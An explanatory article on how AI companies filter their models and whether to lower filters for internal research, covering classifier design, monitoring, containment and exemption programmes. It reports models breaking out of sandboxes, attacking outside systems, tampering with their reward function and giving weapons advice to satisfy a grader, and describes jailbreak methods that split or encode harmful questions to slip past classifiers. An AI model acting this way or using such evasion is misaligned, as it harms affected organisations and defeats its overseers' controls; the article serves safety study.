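# Safety filters inside AI companies: whether to lower them for internal research, and how competition affects the choice

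## What safety filters are, and how use inside a company differs

A safety filter is a safeguard that stops an AI model from giving dangerous help, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or working code for breaking into a hospital's network. The companies that build the most capable language models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), put these filters on the products they sell. They use two techniques, refusal training and blocking classifiers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Blocking classifiers are separate programs that score requests and answers and stop the ones that look dangerous.

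Inside AI companies, employees, contractors, outside testers and automated systems often use the same models as customers, or newer unreleased ones, with some safeguards switched off. Sometimes the work requires this. For example, researchers can't measure how much a model knows about pathogens if it refuses every question about them. In other cases, safeguards have been off because of an oversight. Staff, executives and outside critics disagree about how far the practice should go, and competition affects what the companies choose.

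### What a customer's request passes through

Anthropic's deployment safeguards report of May 2025 lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls among the protections on its public models. Refusal training is a fourth layer.

Account checks determine who may use a model and which version they get. Most customers get the standard version, but a few get one with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company provides versions with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to organisations testing its models' hacking ability and to some early-access partners.

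Refusal training changes the model itself. Anthropic says that when its evaluation and detection systems find harmful outputs, training teams change the reward models (programs that score answers during training) or the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Because refusal training alters the model's parameters, no setting turns it off. A company that wants a model without it has to keep a separate version, known as a helpful-only model, which follows even dangerous instructions.

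Users can sometimes get a model to drop its refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around safeguards. Blocking classifiers are meant to stop harmful exchanges when that happens. Early systems had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past both. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful question through a harmless-looking computer program and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in riddles and code names, so that the output was hard to interpret without the question. Such attacks can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two of them. The gap between those two scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the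 model's ability.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Running a capable classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the final system works in two stages. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, screens everything. At each token (a word or piece of a word) it computes

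p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b),

where ψ stands for the model's internal activations, W and b are numbers fixed in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed ψ in the course of answering. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second and more accurate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic compares the step to escalating a request "to a manager". In a trial on a month of real traffic the probe escalated about 5.5% of it and the whole system refused 0.05%, so for each refusal roughly 110 exchanges went up to the second stage.

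Monitoring, the last layer, records and reviews what users do, often hours later, and doesn't have to block anything. It can catch a person who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic's newest method is self-assessment, which *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced in October. After each answer, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then notes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

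People decide how to respond to a flag. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that its threat team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fake dating apps to suspected state hacking. The company passed intelligence to authorities where it thought that appropriate. All of this requires records, but some business customers' contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a product for these customers that looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

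### Dangerous users and misbehaving models

The layers above protect against users who might misuse the model, while other safeguards protect against harm the model might cause on its own. These other safeguards matter most for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent can do damage nobody asked for by misunderstanding its task or by pursuing it in ways its user would never have approved.

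According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company's engineers would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but now "that level of access is routine". The paper divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Containment aims to limit the harm. A sandbox, a closed computing environment, keeps an agent's actions from reaching other systems. Limits on permissions keep the agent away from passwords and data it doesn't need. Containment also includes monitoring, in this case of the agent's own actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's internal protections into monitoring after the fact and "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that can stop an agent mid-task.

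So "lowering the filters" can mean two different things. A company that exempts a biologist's account from the weapons classifier, but keeps the biologist's agent in a sealed sandbox, gives up protection against a dangerous user. If it instead gives an engineer's coding agent access to its servers, it gives up protection against a misbehaving model, even if the agent still refuses every weapons question. Much of the public argument doesn't distinguish between the two. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as telling reporters that in the labs "internal safeguards have not been deployed", and that models were running with "cyber safeguards off". The second remark is about misuse filters, but the first could be about either kind of protection.

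Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic states that the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models. Nobody had meant to give them internet access.

The two groups also overlap in practice. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what those models did. That makes sense, because a classifier that stops a criminal from getting attack code will also stop an agent from writing it without being asked. So a company that exempts researchers because it trusts them can remove a protection against the model without noticing.

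### Who the insiders are and what they do

Work inside a company that touches the filters falls roughly into four kinds:

- **Safety research and red-teaming**, that is, attacking one's own system to find its weak points. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and set it against the classifiers that guard its models against biological-weapons requests. Outsiders had attacked the same classifiers for bounties between April and September 2026. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier, the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 pairings, and it took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months.
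- **Capability evaluations**, which test the most a model can do, usually to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic runs them without the public safeguards because "our goal is to measure what the underlying model can do".
- **Everyday coding and research.** In August 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff "heavily used" an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 is for internal use only.
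- **Collecting human feedback.** People talk with a model and rate its answers, and the company trains on the ratings.

Only the first two involve work that itself requires dangerous output. A programmer fixing a data pipeline will seldom trigger a weapons classifier, so switching it off helps little. The sandbox and permission limits are more likely to get in the programmer's way.

An insider is anyone who gets access through the company rather than through a customer account. Insiders include employees and contractors, and contractors can far outnumber employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors worked.

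Outside testers get widely varying amounts of access. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with the model's reasoning visible. It also got answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and scores on 212 benchmarks. Government testers in the United States and Britain have had more access. Anthropic gave them versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, as well as helpful-only variants, and let them see the classifiers' scores directly. It did this so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against one defence after another.

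Agents are the newest kind of user inside AI companies. An employee may start dozens of them, each with part of that employee's access. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than its newly tightened standard.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a researcher needs examples to train a classifier against biological weapons. She asks a model for two hundred messages that an attacker might send, some blunt and some disguised as homework or fiction. This is an ordinary step in building a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic data, meaning examples written by models.

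Suppose she works at a university and has a standard account. The account check lets her in without establishing her purpose. The model may decline, or it may write examples too bland for any attacker to send. If it does write good ones, the exchange classifier scores the text as it appears, and is quite likely to block it halfway down the list because her examples are designed to resemble real ones. Monitoring flags the conversation either way. If she rewords the request twenty times, her record starts to look like that of someone hunting for a jailbreak. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news account of Anthropic's system, describes a nightly process that groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several urgent ones in a day to the safety team. She can explain herself to a person only at that stage.

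Suppose instead that she works at the company and has an exemption, which is permission for named people or systems to use a model with a given filter off. Her login identifies her, and her manager presumably knows about the project. A setting can stop the classifier from blocking while it continues to run and record scores, which leaves a record. Refusal training is harder to lift, so she either coaxes the standard model into helping or asks for a helpful-only version, which will also answer anything else she asks. Her task doesn't require anyone to turn off monitoring, but monitoring will raise many alarms about her, nearly all of them false, and someone has to decide whether to keep reading them.

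Instead of typing the request herself, she could tell an agent to write a hundred thousand examples overnight, train the classifier, attack it, and repeat. The agent would then need her exemption from the misuse filter, but not her passwords or access to the open internet. Anthropic asks outside partners who run cybersecurity tests to keep much the same separation. The model runs with reduced safeguards, but in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and a monitor can end the run.

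### How to tell whether a classifier is any good

The important measures of a classifier are the share of harmful traffic it catches, the share of harmless traffic it flags by mistake (the false-positive rate), and the computing it uses. In a test on synthetic conversations that the testers already knew to be harmful or harmless, Anthropic's classifier for nuclear-weapons questions caught almost 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

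A classifier's catch rate and false-positive rate trade off against each other. The classifier produces a score, and its operators choose the threshold at which it acts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people, so a catch rate quoted without a false-positive rate is close to meaningless.

The main complaints about early systems were cost and needless refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that their classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, measuring weakness by the number of serious jailbreaks that paid attackers found per thousand attempts.

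| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the best-supported result. If the older design in the table cost about what Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The drop in refusals looks smaller here than the headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05%, because the older design, as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, already had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The jailbreak rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks respectively. This is some evidence that the oldest design is easier to jailbreak,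 but the order of the other three could easily be luck. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a jailbreak for the newest system that worked on all eight target questions.

An answer obtained through those attacks counted as harmful if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards earned on the same question. Measuring how well a filter works requires access to the model without it.

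Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-release model, flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures don't count any harm that both miss. The method needs little extra computing, under 2% according to 凤凰网, because the conversation is already in the computer's working memory when the extra instruction arrives.

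Because most conversations are harmless, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If one in a thousand of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would catch 780 of the harmful ones and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so about one flag in fourteen would be real. Reviewers can manage this if they start with the most urgent flags and look for accounts with several. The rate is too high for a live filter, which would turn away twenty times as many people as the 2026 classifier does. Self-assessment also does poorly as a live filter against determined attackers. According to 凤凰网, it cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from a block which wording to change. Anthropic uses it to monitor conversations afterwards, when attackers don't get that feedback.

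This safeguard protects against dangerous users but would be weak against a misbehaving model, because the model would be writing the report on itself.

Refusal rates such as 0.05% are measured on traffic from ordinary customers, who rarely ask about pathogens. The same classifier, at the same threshold, might block most of a day's work for someone red-teaming the biological-weapons classifiers, because nearly all of that person's requests are about pathogens. Each block would be the correct response to the text the classifier was given.

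## The case for lowering filters for internal research

Supporters of lower filters argue that a company can't protect the public from dangerous answers unless some of its own staff, such as red-teamers, can produce and study them. They also argue that tests run with filters on underestimate what a model can do, and that unnecessary blocks slow good research. In their view, known employees need less policing than anonymous customers, and a careful company that restricts its own research may fall behind a careless one. They usually propose a limited exemption that would let one named person use one model with one filter off, for a stated purpose and a fixed time, while the company logs everything.

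### Work that needs dangerous output

Researchers need dangerous output to grade attacks on a classifier as well as to train it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. To grade the answers, Anthropic had to know what a full answer would contain, so it collected answers from a helpful-only model and gave a mark for each detail that recurred in them, such as a temperature or a type of protocol. On the sixth question, the successful jailbreaks averaged 6.0 marks and the helpful-only model 9.6. The gap probably overstates how much detail a successful attack loses, because attackers moved on once they had a passing score. On one of the eight questions,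 the jailbreaks scored higher than the helpful-only model.

Researchers who study misbehaving models are studying the dangerous output itself. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, had helped cause the break-ins of summer 2026. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks of this kind. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it would also give advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave on that scale. A classifier that blocked attack code or weapons advice would have ended those runs just as they became informative.

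This argument is hard to rebut for the teams it covers, but those teams are a small part of any company. Anthropic's experiment also involved no live systems, because a second model simulated the result of every command.

### Why a filtered test understates a model

Suppose a capability evaluation contains 100 dangerous tasks, of which a model can solve 60, and the company requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves 50. If a filter blocks 30% of the tasks at random, the model attempts 70 and solves 42. The company concludes that the model is below the line and misses the danger. In general, a model with a true score of C, behind a filter that blocks a share b of the tasks, gets

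recorded score = C × (1 − b).

With C at 60 and the line at 50, any filter that blocks more than a sixth of the tasks hides the problem.

An evaluator could try to correct for this by dividing 42 by 0.7, which recovers the true score of 60, but this works only because the blocks in the example are random. A real filter blocks the tasks that look most dangerous, and the model may do better or worse on those than on the rest. An evaluator who sees 42 tasks solved and 30 blocked knows only that the true score is between 42 and 72, and so can't tell whether it is above or below the line at 50.

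Real filters can distort scores far more than this. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. It succeeded nearly 80% of the time without safeguards and 1% with them. The lower figure is right for judging what a customer can do with the product, but a company that had only that figure would badly underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Anthropic therefore uses unfiltered scores to compare the model's hacking ability with its predecessor's.

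Switching off the classifiers may not be enough to get the true figure. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced hacking requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all its safeguards and 2.0% in a version for approved security workers that lifts the system-level safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the resistance to these requests therefore came from the model itself, so an evaluator who turned off only the system-level safeguards would still be testing a model that declined 98% of them.

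But retraining a model can change its skill as well as how often it refuses. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also scored higher on ExploitBench, where an agent has 300 turns to build a full exploit against V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A cautious evaluator would test both versions and use the higher score.

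This supports taking the filters off in a closed test, and the summer's incidents show how important it is that the test is closed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model attack its own sandbox before the evaluation begins, with people watching and no internet connection. Testers should also check that each challenge has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. They should state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false.

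The evaluation argument doesn't apply to everyday research. An engineer who asks a model to speed up a training script isn't measuring the model's capabilities, so leaving the filter on doesn't distort any measurement.

### Known people and needless blocks

One argument for lowering filters for internal research is that knowing who is asking protects against misuse better than a filter does. Companies design public filters for users they know almost nothing about. Employees are identified, under contract and usually screened, they could lose their jobs for misuse, and the systems they work on keep logs. If screening makes malicious users a hundred times rarer, a given block is roughly a hundred times less likely to have stopped one, but the filter still hinders honest users just as much.

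Feldman, Feldman and Anton (*Know Your Scientist*, 2026) make a version of this argument for biological design tools, which propose new proteins or predict their structure. They think inspecting content works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new molecule will do, and a novel threat won't resemble anything on a list of known ones. They would rather verify and monitor users, as banks do to prevent money laundering, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists. Their proposal covers scientists in general, but an AI company is better placed than most to vouch for its own staff.

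The argument depends on companies actually doing the screening and logging. The Next Web reported that at Anthropic, the setting that lifted the filter for contractors also turned off the logs. The companies also don't assume that vetting prevents all misuse. Anthropic listed exploiting trusted users' exemptions as one way someone might get sustained help with a weapon. It judged this unlikely, but paid outside firms to watch for leaked passwords and keys from exempted organisations. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks on security workers are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A malicious insider may also do more harm than a malicious customer, because the insider has more expertise and a stronger model. Even when an employee is trustworthy, an agent working under that employee's login may still misbehave.

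The complaint about needless blocks has better evidence, though most of it comes from customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many network defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a question, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

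In August a rewritten classifier cut these switches by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology. Anthropic illustrates how hard it is to separate dangerous research from beneficial research with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

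OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6-Cyber is a rare public example of a company's own staff working with a less restricted model. OpenAI used it to study V8, Google's JavaScript engine, and found two unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of the engine's protections. Its researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the flaw it catalogued as CVE-2026-15903. In the core of a popular operating system, the model also found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges. This work is valuable, but OpenAI did not test the ordinary model on the same software, so it is unclear how much of the work depended on fewer refusals.

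The evidence is thinner for AI safety research itself. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a small 2025 experiment, tested four models on rewriting a harmful request, together with its context, as a harmless one of the same length and technical level. The models received the same 100 items in three runs with fixed generation settings, and their refusals were compared with and without the phrase "for AI safety research". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often with the phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave partial or degraded answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

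The result covers one phrase, one task and public models that have long since been replaced. A researcher could also avoid the extra refusals by deleting the phrase. Newer models may refuse less in general. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has among the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. Still, the experiment points to a real difficulty, because a model that refused less whenever someone typed "for AI safety research" would also refuse attackers less. Honest researchers therefore need permission based on something the company has checked, rather than on their own explanation in the prompt.

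Companies would need to measure how many hours lower filters would save their researchers, because they can't infer this from how often a model refuses customers' requests. The argument from competition also needs evidence that lower filters would change a company's position relative to its rivals. OpenAI used a version of this argument to justify wider access for security workers, saying that other companies and freely downloadable models would soon offer similar hacking capabilities to everyone.

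### The limited exemption and its precedents

AI companies already place fewer restrictions on some outsiders. By May 2025 Anthropic was letting some customers use models without the blocking classifiers, after staff manually checked whether each organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. Larger schemes followed in 2026, mostly for cybersecurity.

OpenAI launched one such programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The post explained that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it, so restrictions had got in the way of good-faith work. By May the programme had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ. The default model declined to produce a working demonstration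 of a published flaw, while the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. That version declined to run the exploit against a live address, and only the most permissive model built the attack.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company kept from the public while it worked on better safeguards. Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners used it to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic had already used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Because the partners had a stronger model as well as fewer restrictions, we can't tell from the count how many fewer flaws they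 would have found with the same model under normal restrictions.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a wider scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. That scheme and OpenAI's current rules together provide a model for most parts of a limited exemption.

| Part of the exemption | Closest match in a public programme |
|---|---|
| Named person | Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in its middle tier and 25 in its top tier, and counts every administrator |
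| Stated purpose | Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work and, for the top tier, what the tier below prevents them from doing |
| Particular model | OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, even from organisations in its highest tier |
| One filter at a time | Anthropic changes only the cybersecurity safeguards; those for biology stay on |
| Logging left on | Anthropic requires data retention, except for organisations that already have an exemption from it |
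| Expiry date | Anthropic limits the access keys in its lowest tier to seven days |

Each condition makes up for a weakness in another. If a named person's password is stolen, a short-lived key limits how long the thief has access. A stated purpose is of little use unless someone can compare it with the logs. Expiry has the weakest precedent, because only the key expires, and the underlying approval stays in place. Anthropic can withdraw that approval at any time, but someone has to notice that the project has ended.

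OpenAI adds a precaution that an internal system could easily copy. It explains that after a user is approved, an administrator still has to enable the access and the user has to turn it on for a request. A security researcher can therefore return to the standard safeguards for ordinary coding. The programmes have also become stricter for stronger models. OpenAI's lower tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, for which users need the higher tier.

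Customers must meet several conditions under these contracts. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. An AI company that cites these programmes as precedents for exempting its own staff would have to meet similar terms itself to be consistent.

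Refusal training doesn't suit this design, because a helpful-only model has no refusals on any subject. To remove refusals in only one field, a company has to train a separate model for that field, as OpenAI did for hacking, and that model may still fall short. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-5.6-Cyber, failed to complete more than four in ten of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

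## The case for keeping filters on inside the company

People who want filters kept on inside AI companies expect exemptions to spread beyond their intended limits. They argue that a company's newest models are its most capable and least tested, that a criminal can take over a trusted employee's account, and that an agent can do harm no matter who instructs it. They also object that outsiders can't check what happens before a model's release. But many of these critics ask for monitoring and containment rather than misuse filters, and some of their arguments support only monitoring and containment.

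### From warning to practice

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is an early full statement of the case, and Apollo called it the first report of its kind. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, observed that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, while most attention goes to the products the public uses. It suggested that safeguards on internal models may be weaker and that companies may have less incentive to improve them, but it called this part speculative. The report's notes also mention helpful-only models and insider threats, though Apollo left insider threats outside its scope.

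Internal use has grown greatly since then. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures on its own work. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that they carried out on their own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. That summer, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

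The paper's lead author, Alan Chan, and his co-author Sam Manning, both of GovAI, briefed reporters in Washington on 29 September, the day after the paper appeared. The paper is about a future risk, but Gioino reports that the two spent most of the briefing on problems they said already existed. Chan said that internal safeguards had not been deployed and that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought that missing cyber safeguards and too little red-teaming may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he named no specific case.

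The companies' statements support part of this. OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led its agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has said much the same about the public safeguards in its tests. But both statements are about evaluations of hacking ability, where a company has a good reason to switch off the cyber filter. They don't show how often staff do ordinary work with filters off, and Chan gave no figure either.

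### The newest models

A company's staff normally use a new model before its customers do. The company may not have finished testing the model or building its safeguards by then, so its most capable model may have the weakest protection. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with products such as cars and children's toys, for which testing before sale works because the main danger is to the buyer. An AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company if someone steals it, misuses it or gives it too much access.

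Some models might also stay internal permanently. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that people in and around OpenAI and Anthropic have debated reserving future models for internal use. Many of them fear that the newest models are unsafe to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers how it uses models itself. Anthropic therefore accepts the principle behind this argument, though the statement doesn't commit it to any particular filter for staff.

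Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem to get worse. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark. They consider what would happen if AI systems did all the work of improving AI software. Better software would then provide more or better automated researchers, who would improve the software further. If A is the quality of the software, its growth rate in their model is

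(1/A) dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ measures how much additional research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Averaging estimates from three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. At that speed, a model that staff used for three months before its release would be followed by two and a half years' worth of further progress, at today's pace, before any outsider saw it.

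The 17 months begin only once automation is complete, and the estimates are shaky. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for λ/β includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data. But the argument about untested models needs only a gap between first internal use and adequate testing, and that gap already exists without a tenfold acceleration.

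The best reply is that a company has to run a model to test it. If it required complete safeguards before any internal use, it could never find out which safeguards it needed. A new model also has far fewer users inside the company than it will have after release, so fewer people might misuse it.

This reply justifies a closed evaluation, but it doesn't justify giving the model to every programmer the same week. A company can test first and widen access afterwards. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring an independent evaluation before internal deployment. Companies can also put an existing blocking classifier in front of a new model at once, because the classifier is a separate program. The recent design that uses the least compute includes a linear probe that reads the model's own activations, so engineers have to retrain the probe for each model. The classifier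 would rarely interrupt everyday coding.

### Trusted people and stolen accounts

Opponents of lower filters argue that a blocking classifier checks the request itself, so it still works when the company is wrong about the person making it. Supporters say that a company knows its employees, but opponents reply that this knowledge dates from when it hired them. Since then, a thief may have stolen an employee's password, someone may have begun blackmailing the employee, or the employee may have changed.

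The number of exempted people also affects the risk. Suppose that each exempted account has a probability p of coming under hostile control in a given year, through malice, coercion or theft. If the cases are independent, the probability that this happens to at least one of n accounts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each account exempted from the filters independently has a one in ten thousand chance of being misused, a number chosen only for illustration. The chance that at least one is misused is about 0.2% with 20 exempted accounts and about 39% with 5,000. A general exemption for employees can therefore be dangerous even if each employee is much less likely than a customer to misuse a model. One misused account may be enough to cause serious harm, particularly if its model is stronger than anything a customer can use.

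The same arithmetic supports a limited exemption, whose defenders want to keep n small. They can also argue that a misuse filter is a poor defence against a skilled insider. Someone who helped build the classifier knows what it misses, and someone with enough access can change its settings or copy the model and run it elsewhere. These filters also have limits against outsiders. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises an update to the International AI Safety Report, describes safeguards against misuse as improved but still fragile against sophisticated attacks.

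A filter helps most against a thief with a stolen password and no special knowledge. Against an expert insider, a company gets more protection from limits on who can copy a model, a second person's approval for changes to its settings, and logs that the user can't edit. These measures protect a company whether or not it grants exemptions. A company without these measures has a weak case for granting exemptions, because it couldn't find out afterwards what an exempted account had done.

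### Agents that do harm themselves

A trustworthy employee can still start an agent that behaves in untrustworthy ways. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, so his argument doesn't assume that models are malicious. He adds that companies already know how to manage people in that position by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries.

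With traditional software, Nadella writes, engineers could trace a behaviour to a specific piece of code. They can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. He therefore wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, and cites a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, summarises his seven principles. They apply to a research agent in fairly direct ways:

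| Nadella's principle | What it could mean for a research agent |
|---|---|
| Model diversity | A different model checks the agent's results |
| Observe everything | The system records each command where the agent can't alter the record |
| Verifiability | Engineers regularly attack the whole system, including its sandbox |
| Independent controls | The company sets the agent's permissions outside the model |
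| Independent auditability | Reviewers can establish what happened without relying on the agent's account |
| Containment | An authorised person can stop the agent in the middle of a task |
| Incident disclosure | The company tells those affected and shares which controls failed |

Nadella warned businesses in general that a model provider's assurances don't relieve them of responsibility. In an AI company, the provider and the user are the same organisation, so independent control requires either outsiders or a separate team with authority to overrule the researchers.

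Research agents pose another danger because their work goes into the next generation of models. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems (ones pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) could "poison" the development of their successors. They also expect that as people do less of the research themselves, they will lose the expertise needed to notice such problems.

Automated research could produce more work than people can check. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on an AI research run of up to eight hours, so that many tokens would correspond to 20 million researcher-days of work. Each of 5,000 human researchers would then have to supervise 4,000 days of work every day. The estimate assumes expert-level agents at today's running costs, and it could be ten times too high or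 too low. It also counts the company's entire capacity, most of which serves other purposes. But even if only 1% went to research, each person would have 40 days of work to supervise every day. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* also identifies the volume of output that people would have to supervise as one way automated research differs from human research.

There are strong reasons to put safeguards on research agents, but a misuse filter is mostly the wrong safeguard. An agent that exceeds its permissions may read a password file, change a test's settings or send data to another machine. A weapons classifier isn't designed to block these actions. Permission limits, monitoring and a sandbox address them directly.

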